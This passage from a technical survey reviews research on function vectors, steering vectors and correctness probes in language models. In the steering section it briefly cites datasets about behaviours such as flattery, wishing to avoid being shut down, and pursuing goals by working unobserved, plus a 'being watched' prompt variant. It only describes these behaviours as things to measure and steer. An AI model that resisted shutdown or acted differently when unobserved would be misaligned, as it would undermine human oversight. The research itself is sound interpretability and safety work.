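For most tasks, a vector worked nearly as well on other templates as on the one it came from. In the base Llama, antonyms stayed at 74% and capitals fell from 67% to 63%. English to Spanish had the largest drop, from 83% to 66%, because a few of the templates gave poor vectors to begin with. In all six models, how well a vector worked on its own template strongly predicted how well it worked on the others (correlations of 0.80 to 0.93).

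The two studies are mostly consistent once we account for how much the format changes in each. All of Nadaf's templates are open-ended and in English, so the model always has to recall a word and output it. In multiple choice, the answer is already in the prompt, and the model has to compare four options, pick one and output its letter.

Changing the language has an intermediate effect. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of the Llama models, found that function vectors for the same relation still grouped together across two languages. Only the multiple-choice format broke up the groups. The grouping across languages matches the "salty" example, where the vector from French examples kept the relation and changed only the language of the answer.

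The two studies also differ in what the vector has to add to the prompt. Each of Nadaf's templates already names the task with a word such as "antonym" or "capital", so a vector that merely encouraged a short, direct answer could raise the score. The vectors also worked best on the tasks that the models did best without them (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87). In Opiełka and colleagues' mixed prompts, the vector has to determine which of two relations the model applies. In Todd and colleagues' prompts without examples, it has to supply the relation, and there new templates did lower the average.

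The two studies also computed their vectors differently. Nadaf took the average activation on prompts with examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. Since both sets of prompts use the same template, the subtraction should remove some of what is specific to that template. Opiełka and colleagues summed the heads' outputs without subtracting anything.

The steering experiments are better evidence of format dependence than the near-right angles are. In Nadaf's results, after accounting for the task, a vector's cosine with the vector from the target template explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer. Plain cosines were also unreliable for the probes that Ying and colleagues studied.

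In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from examples of translation from English into one language, then applied them to translation into other languages. In three models, correct translations consistently rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the tokens that gained most came from several languages. Most of the top attention heads were the same across target languages. A higher rank is a weaker result than a correct translation, because a word that rises from 5,000th place to 50th still won't appear in the output.

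Opiełka and colleagues saw something similar in their mixed prompts, where function vectors from Spanish examples pushed the model toward French translations almost as much as those from French examples did. It looks as if the vector contains a general signal for "foreign language" and the rest of the prompt determines which language. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that emotion-detection vectors from one language also work in several others.

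### Instructions in place of examples

A prompt can describe a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) adapts Todd and colleagues' method to such instructions, using about 50 tasks. It replaces the method's shuffled examples with unrelated text, such as passages from Wikipedia or instructions for a different task.

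In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts with neither examples nor instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But they did poorly on prompts with shuffled examples, where vectors made from examples do well.

The two methods also selected mostly different heads. Their top 20 lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The overlap of four is more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The shared heads' outputs for examples and for instructions were more alike in later layers.

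In most models, adding both vectors worked better than adding either one alone. Part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the activations, since Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models. Each vector may also contain something the other lacks.

A better sign of partial overlap comes from choosing heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs on the other. Accuracy fell in both cases, but in most tests it fell less when the heads were chosen with instructions and their outputs were recorded on examples. So the heads that matter for instructions also carry some information about the task when the model sees examples, and the reverse is less true.

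Vectors from instructions were weaker in base models than in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. But in three base models, a vector from the fine-tuned version raised accuracy to nearly the same level as in the fine-tuned model. In the Llama 3.2 models, it had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

### Relations and tasks that resist transfer

Some relations may have no common representation, even when attention heads are chosen for stability. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) found stable concept vectors for "antonym" and "category". The average cosine similarity between prompts with the same relation was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They found nothing comparable for "previous" and "next".

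They presented the relations "previous" and "next" in three ways. In the first, the model had to name the neighbour of an item in a familiar sequence, such as Tuesday after Monday. In the other two, the model was given a row of letters or words containing an asterisk and had to name the letter or word just before or after it. The concept vectors grouped by familiar sequence and by whether the row contained letters or words, but did not separate "previous" from "next" consistently across the three presentations.

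This comparison is harder than the one for antonyms because the model must recall the day after Monday from memory but search the prompt for the word after an asterisk. These may be two different relations that share the English word "next", much as "gender" can refer to different things in different studies. The paper connects the result to language models' difficulty with letter-string puzzles.

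For some other tasks, no single vector works well even within one format. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) extracted task vectors from Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the vectors improved when the prompt contained more examples. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models counted much more accurately with 32 examples in the prompt than with a few, but the vectors taken from the 32-example prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of something as it reads, which a vector from one token may not capture.

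Negation gives a similar contrast. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested function vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, using only sentences that the models got right with ten examples. The vectors worked well for finding the negation word in a sentence, with accuracies of up to about 90% for GPT-J and 80% for Qwen3-4B. They scored between 0% and 50% on finding the words that the negation applies to, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often". These scores depended partly on whether the model had to copy out the words, put them in brackets or give only the last one.

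Li and colleagues also found that task vectors work only when taken from particular tokens, especially the colon just before the answer, even though a linear classifier could identify the task from activations throughout the prompt. Concept vectors show the same gap between what researchers can read from a model and what drives its answer, since they sometimes identified the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong.

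### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

Most of these experiments keep the same kind of input and change the prompt around it. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, instead moved an operation from one set of symbols to another. The sets were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p and the sixteen four-digit binary strings. The operations were "next", "previous" and "mirror", which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last and so on.

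To test whether an operation carries over from numbers to letters, Qwen2.5-7B is prompted for the number before 3 and then for the number after 3. Subtracting the second activation from the first should leave whatever distinguishes "previous" from "next". This difference is then added to the activation for a prompt requesting the letter after i. If the operation carries over, the model's answer should shift away from j and toward h.

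Shan deliberately shifted every symbol by five places, so 3 is matched with i, which is in position 8 counting from zero, rather than with the letter in position 3. If the difference contained only the answer to the number question, which is 2, it would push toward c instead of h.

Shan chose 36 candidates in advance by combining two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six switches between operations. Shan also set the rules for success before the second of two rounds of data became available. The only candidate to pass in both rounds was the switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in the more explicit wording.

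The one-in-36 figure makes the result look worse than it is, because most candidates were not tested. A candidate was tested only if the model could perform both operations on both sets of symbols almost perfectly. Twelve candidates met that condition in the first round, and five of them passed the test. Six met it in the second round, and three passed. One of those three was the same switch, from "next" to "previous", in the other wording. The reverse switch, from "previous" to "next", passed in the first round but failed in the second.

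Shan scored each intervention so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model favors h over j as strongly as it does when prompted for the previous letter. The successful candidate scored 0.55 on average, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors of the same length. However, a difference taken from the wrong pair of operations still scored 0.29, so only about half of the effect was specific to the operation. That specific part was 0.37 in one direction between numbers and letters and 0.16 in the other.

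This is weaker than finding one vector for "previous". Shan computed a new difference for every number and applied it only to the matching letter, without testing whether a single average would work for all. The result is therefore compatible with the Llama models having no stable representation of "previous". It also comes from only one model and two neighbouring layers.

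## Steering vectors

Shan computed a separate difference between activations for every number. To make a steering vector, researchers average such differences over many prompts that do or don't bring out a behaviour such as flattery or a wish to avoid being shut down. They then add the same vector to the activations for every input, so it is useful only if it transfers to new cases.

### Computing and adding the vector

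A popular recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses multiple-choice questions. One question shows the model a statement about pursuing its goals better by working unobserved, and asks whether the model would say such a thing, with "No" as option A and "Yes" as option B. Researchers run the model on each question $x_i$ twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour ($y_i^+$) filled in and once with the other answer ($y_i^-$). They record the activation $a$ at the answer token in a middle layer and average the differences:

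$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

Steering adds $\lambda v$ to the model's activation at the same layer when the model answers a new question. $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative $\lambda$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. The letter assigned to the answer that matches the behaviour is randomised, so the difference between "A" and "B" cancels out of the average.

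The average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the vector runs from the average of the non-matching answers to the average of the matching ones. The shape probe in the earlier example ran from the circles to the squares in the same way.

Researchers usually measure the effect of steering by comparing logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the matching answer's logit minus the other answer's. Steering works on an input if it raises this difference.

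### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large test of whether steering works on individual inputs. The test used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B and 40 datasets, most of them about personality, political and ethical views, or attitudes that could make an AI system dangerous.

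Earlier work had mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues found that for every behaviour, the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. In several datasets, this happened for almost half of the inputs.

The answer format explains part of this variation. In some datasets the vector worked better when the matching answer was A, and in others when it was B. There was a similar split between "Yes" and "No". Balancing the training data can't remove this bias, because they were already balanced. In many datasets, the answer format left most of the variation unexplained.

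Tan and colleagues then tested transfer to new settings by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The behaviours that were easiest to steer with the original prompt tended to remain the easiest, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But the steering effects were weaker on average, particularly in Qwen.

Vectors also transferred somewhat better between two prompts if the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between the difference in unsteered behaviour and the success of transfer was -0.26 for Llama and -0.46 for Qwen. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't already show.

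How well steering worked depended more on the dataset than on the model. Across datasets, effect strengths in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.769, or 0.586 under the changed prompts. Both models saw the same questions, so the correlation may reflect how the questions were written as well as the behaviour they were about.

These tests also bear on the linear representation hypothesis. If a direction represents a concept in every context, it should keep working when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues point out that success in the original setting shows only local linearity, which relation maps built from derivatives also rely on.

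### Seven kinds of training prompt

If the training prompts caused the unreliability, better prompts should produce more reliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets from the same collection. They varied three parts of the prompt: a filled-in answer, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples. A prompt needs at least one of these to create a contrast, which leaves seven combinations. They computed each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 others.

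All seven types raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. About a third of inputs still moved the wrong way. The table gives the range of these shares. Its figures for the most steerable datasets come from Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in 2026), which extends the study.

| Inputs | Share that moved the wrong way |
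|---|---|
| All datasets together, depending on the prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Individual datasets | 3% to 50% |
| Six most steerable datasets, depending on the prompt type | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| Six least steerable datasets | About half |

An input counts as reversed if its logit difference drops at all, so these figures don't measure how many answers changed. They show that a vector with a positive average effect can still be little better than chance at steering a given input in the intended direction.

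The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between them ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. The most similar were those from prompts that combined a filled-in answer with instructions, examples or both (0.61 to 0.86). Similarity was lower between vectors from prompts with a filled-in answer and vectors from prompts without one. Braun and colleagues suggest this is because a model has to do different things when it is about to produce the answer and when it is about to produce what follows it.

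Despite these differences, the prompt types mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. The correlations for individual inputs were more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors for one behaviour can therefore have the same average effect while working on different inputs, so equal scores don't show that the vectors represent the same thing. Function vectors from different question formats had the same problem.

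### Why averaging conflicting differences works badly

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. The first is agreement among the training differences, measured by their average cosine with the vector. In the most steerable datasets, the differences pointed roughly the same way as the vector, while in the least steerable ones they were scattered, with some at right angles to the vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer reversed inputs.

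When differences point in opposite directions, adding their average can have the reverse of the intended effect on some inputs. Suppose all differences have length 1, 60% point one way and 40% point the opposite way, and adding an input's own difference would change its answer. The average has length $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and points in the majority's direction. Adding it moves 60% of inputs slightly in the right direction and 40% slightly in the wrong one, and a larger multiplier increases both effects.

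Differences can also point in different directions without being opposed. If they fall equally often along 16 mutually perpendicular directions, their average has a cosine of 0.25 with each. Steering with this average doesn't push any input in the opposite direction, but most of the vector is perpendicular to the direction each input needs.

In both cases, the average is much shorter than the differences that went into it. If the differences $d_i$ all have length $L$, their average cosine with $v$ depends only on the two lengths, because the average of the $d_i$ is $v$ itself:

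$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \cos(d_i, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{d_i \cdot v}{L\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L}$$

Braun found that the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since lengths varied little within a dataset, the formula implies that the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector is roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. The average cosine between two individual differences is approximately the square of this, so about 0.25 and less than 0.06.

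Even the most steerable behaviours are thus no more coherent by this measure than grammatical endings in word2vec, whose offsets had an average cosine of about 0.3. The comparison is slightly biased against steering vectors, because the part of each difference that distinguishes "A" from "B" also lowers the cosines, and averaging is supposed to cancel that part.

More training data would not help much. For most datasets, a steering vector computed from 100 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector computed from 500. The average vector doesn't suit many of the inputs, even though it is well determined.

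The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two classes of activations. Braun and colleagues measured the distance along the vector between the centres of the two classes and divided it by the spread within each class, which would give 3 for the red shapes in the earlier example. In steerable datasets, the activations for matching and non-matching answers formed two distinct clusters. In the other datasets the clusters overlapped, so it was hard to tell from an activation's position along the vector which answer the model had been given.

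Braun's thesis also projected the activations onto directions chosen by two standard classifiers. Those directions separated the classes even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model has a better direction for the behaviour, because a single direction can almost always separate 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels.

Agreement and separation are only correlated with successful steering. Braun notes that all three could result from the model having one coherent direction for the behaviour, and that testing this would require control over how a model represents the behaviour. The results come from one fairly old model and from multiple-choice questions, although earlier studies found that effects on such questions generally match effects on free text.

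Agreement among the training differences is also a poor guide for choosing between prompt types. When prompts had instructions but no filled-in answer, the differences were so similar that, for most datasets, a vector computed from ten questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the final vector. Yet these vectors were no more reliable than those from other prompt types, probably because every positive prompt began with the same instruction and the differences were similar partly because of its wording. The same problem affects the shift between two prompts averaged over a thousand words.

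### Predicting a vector from a description

Researchers made each of these vectors from examples of the behaviour they then used it to steer. Making a vector for a concept without any examples of it is harder. Researchers don't expect a vector for flattery to produce legal jargon, so the question is whether a network can learn to make steering vectors for concepts in general. Christ and colleagues tried something similar with relation maps, and their network succeeded on ordinary relations only when its training set included a closely related one.

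*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs parameters for another network. The hypernetwork is a copy of the language model Gemma 2 with the last few layers removed. It takes a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" as input, and a small extra network turns its final activation into a steering vector. *HyperSteer* adds this vector to the original Gemma's activations at layer 20, for every token.

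The original model stayed fixed during training. For each pair of a concept and a user prompt, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a response that expresses the concept. They then adjusted the hypernetwork so that its vector made Gemma more likely to produce that response.

The first of three versions takes only the description as input, so it produces one vector per concept. The second also takes the user's prompt, and the third replaces the prompt with Gemma's activations on it. The last two can produce a different vector for every prompt.

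The concepts come from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They are labels for features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Typical labels are references to Java interfaces and references to legal terminology. Sun and colleagues trained on up to about 16,000 of these concepts and held out 500 others from the same pool for testing.

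GPT-4o-mini also graded the results. It gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept ($C$), for following the user's instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A response rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any of the three ratings makes the whole score zero, which penalises vectors that produce the concept but ruin the answer.

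| Method | New concepts, Gemma 2B | Training concepts, Gemma 2B | New concepts, Gemma 9B | Training concepts, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one vector per concept | – | 0.178 | – | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per concept | – | 0.509 | – | 0.630 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, description and user's prompt | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
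| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |

The third version scored higher on concepts it had never seen than ReFT-r1 did on concepts it was trained for. ReFT-r1 was the best of the older steering methods in the comparison. The two scores come from different sets of concepts, but prompting scored about the same on both sets, so neither seems much harder.

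The description-only version is a more informative test of shared geometry because it must produce a single vector for each concept. On new concepts, it kept 73% of its score in the smaller model and 84% in the larger one. In the smaller model, it scored well below ReFT-r1 but twice as high as average-difference vectors, even though those were computed from examples of the concept being tested.

Prompting still worked better on new concepts. In this method, GPT-4o-mini turns the description into an instruction that goes before the user's prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, a broader comparison of 23 methods, including HyperSteer, on the same two Gemma models. No method that steers activations expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage to the model's language, abilities or safety.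 When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the steered models often still expressed the concept, but their answers were less relevant and less fluent.

### More training concepts, and what they say about geometry

Sun and colleagues repeated the training with anywhere from 10 concepts to the full set. Each tenfold increase in the number of training concepts raised scores on new concepts by about the same amount. The version that reads activations was ahead at every training set size.

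If the network interpolates between neighbours, we would expect it to do better with a larger training set, which is more likely to include something close to a new concept. The test concepts come from the same pool as the training ones, and Sun and colleagues don't report how close each is to its nearest neighbour. A network that has learned vectors for contracts and court rulings may need little more to handle legal terminology. Most of the concepts are also topics and text formats, so success with them is weak evidence that the network would work for behaviours such as honesty.

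*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes FLAS, a later method that replaces the fixed vector with a learned flow that moves activations according to a description. Its evaluation also relies on unseen AxBench concepts and an automatic judge, and the paper lists broader collections of concepts as future work.

A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence of shared structure. Sun and colleagues trained the description-only version to reproduce the separate ReFT-r1 vectors instead of training it on responses. It scored 0.375 on ten new concepts, compared with 0.340 when trained on responses. So vectors trained separately for each concept are at least partly predictable from what the concepts mean.

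That is a weaker claim than a common direction or a simple rule of vector arithmetic. The hypernetwork can be nearly as large as the model it steers, so it can learn a very complicated function from descriptions to vectors. It may also turn the description into a kind of compressed prompt, which would not require the vectors for different concepts to have anything in common. When the activation-reading version started from random weights instead of Gemma's, its score on ten new concepts fell from 0.623 to 0.582, so Gemma's original training helps but isn't essential.

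Sun and colleagues also examined 250 steering vectors for each of ten concepts. Vectors for the same concept were closely aligned. In the version that reads activations, vectors for different concepts were also somewhat similar, which Sun and colleagues attribute to shared prompt templates and sentence structure. In a first search, they found no geometric structure among vectors that share a concept, and they suspect that their test prompts were too similar to reveal any. They ran that search only within concepts, so it doesn't show whether related concepts have related vectors.

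### Unseen concepts in image models

*HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test, in image models, with a much smaller network of about 5 million parameters. The network takes a description encoded by CLIP and predicts how much to stretch and shift each activation in an image generator. The test used 777 visual concepts, such as "Caravaggio", "ukiyo-e" and "underwater", and held out 167 of them.

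On the held-out concepts, the predicted changes produced the concept about as well as LinEAS, a method that fits each concept separately. On one generator, HyperTransport scored 0.280 on an automatic measure of how well the image matched the concept, compared with 0.278 for LinEAS and 0.204 without steering. In more than half of the comparisons between HyperTransport and prompting, people had no preference. When they did, they chose HyperTransport 70% of the time. They judged HyperTransport's images less faithful to the original prompt (44% against 58% on the same generator).

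How well HyperTransport worked on new concepts depended on the encoder. With CLIP encoders, the improvement over an unsteered model was about 20% smaller for new concepts than for training concepts. With MiniLM, an encoder trained only on text, it was about 40% smaller, even though the two kinds of encoder did almost equally well on training concepts. Like Christ and colleagues' network for relation maps, HyperTransport can use only similarities that its input already represents.

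Maiorca and colleagues argue that their results go beyond interpolation, because many test concepts are far from the training concepts on average in CLIP's space. But a test concept can be far from most training concepts and still be close to one of them. Their list includes "cyberpunk", "cyberpunk aesthetic", "cyberpunk era" and "cyberpunk lighting", so a random split will often leave a concept similar to a test concept in the training set.

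## Probes for whether an answer is correct

Language models give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. A correctness probe uses the model's activations to tell the two apart. To train one, researchers put a set of questions to a model, grade its answers, and save an activation $h$ for each question. They then fit a weight vector $\theta$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot h + b)}}$$

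is close to 1 for right answers and close to 0 for wrong ones. Some skip the fitting and use the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers as $\theta$.

The activation can come from the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or from the end of its answer. Some researchers supply right and wrong answers instead of using the model's own. This avoids having to grade the model's answers, but the probe then classifies text that the model read rather than wrote.

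Correctness probes can transfer well to new cases. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. But a useful probe for a general-purpose chatbot also has to work on subjects that its training questions didn't cover.

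### Seven question sets

Earlier studies disagreed about whether correctness probes carry over from one task to another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this with seven question sets. Natural Questions, SimpleQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD cover general knowledge, and the last two come with a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP simple arithmetic problems, and GSM8K harder mathematical word problems. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini.

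They trained a probe on each set, using activations from the end of the model's own answer, and tested it on the other six. The probes for TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA worked on each other's questions, but probes transferred poorly to and from the biology and mathematics sets. For most combinations of training and test set, the probe scored much lower than one trained on the test set's own kind of question. The pattern was similar in all three models, at two layers and at two token positions.

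Probes with more similar directions tended to transfer better. In Qwen, most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, had a cosine above 0.7. Across all combinations, the cosine correlated at 0.59 with how close the transferred probe's performance came to the dedicated probe's.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that the directions are nearly orthogonal and that this causes the failures, but both claims are a bit strong. A cosine just under 0.5 is far from a right angle, and in the example of red and blue shapes, a cosine of that size still gave an AUROC of 0.86. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation and doesn't establish a cause. The reported p-value of 0.00004 also overstates the evidence, because the 42 combinations share only 21 different cosines.

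They also trained sparse probes, which set many weights to zero and did about as well. The sparse probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their nonzero entries, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15%. These overlaps are only suggestive, because when several entries carry similar information, a sparse probe may keep one of them almost arbitrarily.

In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed their own clusters, and right and wrong answers differed much less than the tasks did. The tasks could still share a direction for correctness, just as red and blue shapes could lie far apart but have exactly parallel shape directions.

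### Leaving the target out and putting it in

A probe trained only on trivia might learn patterns specific to trivia, and more varied training might prevent that. Azizian and colleagues tested this by choosing one dataset as the target and combining data or probes from the others in several ways.

| Probe | Labelled examples from the target | Performance on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated probe | Yes | Best |
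| One linear probe trained on the six other sets | No | Much worse |
| Weighted sum of the six other probes | Yes, to choose the weights | Worse |
| Mixture of 16 small nonlinear probes, trained on the six other sets | No | Worse, about the same as the linear probe |
| One linear probe trained on all seven sets | Yes | Slightly worse |
| Plain sum of the seven separate probes | Yes | Slightly worse |

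Training on six varied datasets did not produce a probe that worked on the seventh, the target. The mixture of nonlinear probes also failed, even in a version that used the target's results to choose the training settings. The weighted sum is more informative because it used labelled target examples to find the best weight for each of the six directions. It still did worse than the dedicated probe, so the target's direction contains something the other six lack.

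Once the target was part of the training data, one probe worked nearly as well as seven dedicated ones. It would be easy to take this as evidence for a general direction of correctness, but the sum of separate probes explains why it isn't. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers on task $j$. The summed probe separates these averages by

$$\Big(\sum_i \theta_i\Big) \cdot \delta_j = \theta_j \cdot \delta_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \theta_i \cdot \delta_j$$

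If the other tasks' probes are at right angles to $\delta_j$, the last sum is zero and only the task's own probe contributes. A single weight vector with 3,584 dimensions can easily combine seven unrelated directions. A probe that does well on every task in its training mixture may therefore have learned seven separate directions instead of one shared direction, and only testing it on a task left out of the mixture can distinguish the two.

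Azizian and colleagues also take the plain sum's success as evidence that the probes are orthogonal, because overlapping probes would interfere with each other. But overlapping probes would interfere only if they pointed in opposing directions, and would reinforce each other if they pointed the same way. Orthogonality alone also doesn't quite fit the result. The sum of seven perpendicular probes of equal length has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{7} \approx 0.38$ with each probe, and with equal noise in every direction this would lower the AUROC in the shapes example from 0.98 to 0.79. Since the real sum did only slightly worse than dedicated probes, either the probes overlap somewhat or the activations for one task vary little along the other tasks' directions.

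### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, report much better transfer from a simpler probe. They recorded activations at the end of each TriviaQA question, before the model answered, and took the difference between the average for questions it went on to get right and the average for those it got wrong. They tested this direction on five other question sets in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on TriviaQA whose only input was an embedding of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model.

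| Test questions | AUROC, direction from TriviaQA | AUROC, text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Countries that won Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text baseline did slightly better on trivia but mostly worse elsewhere, so the activations contain information about the model's chance of answering correctly that is not apparent from the question's wording. The direction from TriviaQA was close to useless on GSM8K. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised its AUROC to at most 0.68.

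The activations did contain some information about GSM8K. A direction computed from GSM8K questions classified new ones with 65% to 67% accuracy, while the one computed from TriviaQA reached 50%. Azizian and colleagues read activations at the end of the answer, and their general-knowledge probes also failed on mathematics. This suggests that the failure isn't only a result of reading activations before the model has worked through a long calculation.

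Models may have a correctness signal specific to mathematics. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained separate small nonlinear probes on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of much harder competition problems, and used them to decide when a model should give up on a problem. Each probe worked nearly as well on the other dataset as the probe trained on that dataset.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that their direction measures confidence. When a model answered "I don't know", its activation for the question usually scored low on the direction. The highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction that tracks how familiar a question's subject is would transfer well between sets of factual questions, but it would help little with GSM8K, where the difficulty lies in the steps of the calculation.

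They also computed directions from the smaller sets. Most of these were nearly at right angles to each other, but those for cities and notable people were more similar to each other and to the one from TriviaQA. The TriviaQA direction transferred best, probably because the dataset's questions are so varied that the peculiarities of any one topic average out. Directions transferred well between more pairs of sets in the 70-billion-parameter Llama than in any other model, but it was the only model of that size.

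How well such probes transfer can depend heavily on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained question-only probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using the trivia sets TriviaQA and PopQA and a new set that includes obscure facts and recent events. Kazei compared each probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the more common outcome. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points within a set and 15.2 after transfer. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average, even though Gemma's probes had the largest margin over it within a set.

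Kazei suggests that Llama 3's training is responsible, because one stage taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly. The experiment can't confirm this, since the three models differ in many other ways.

### A cut-off that works on new questions

As with the shifted shapes, Kazei's negative margins may come from the cut-off rather than the directions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results include a clear case of this in Ministral 8B. The TriviaQA direction ranked questions about cities well (AUROC 0.84), but the cut-off chosen on TriviaQA gave 50% accuracy. A direction and cut-off chosen on cities gave 77%.

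Azizian and colleagues looked for a cut-off that would accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. They trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. They compared the default cut-off with conformal prediction, which sets the cut-off from the scores of held-out examples, and with a version of it designed for multiple tasks.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, average |
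|---|---|---|---|
| Default cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task version | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Ordinary conformal prediction met the target on average but far exceeded it on some tasks. The multi-task version was safer, but it rejected three quarters of the correct answers. Its cut-off is strict to allow for uncertainty about how the probe will behave on the new task, and no choice of cut-off can improve the probe's ranking of answers.

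### Low cosines between noisy directions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave models candidate answers to multiple-choice questions and computed a correctness direction for each of three datasets, using about 50 examples per dataset. The datasets were science questions from ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, no two of these directions had a cosine similarity above about 0.31.

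They tested the ARC direction on other tasks in three small models by picking the answer it scored highest. Compared with picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, this raised accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points on biology and 7 to 22 on world history. On TruthfulQA, it raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell by 11 to 27 points.

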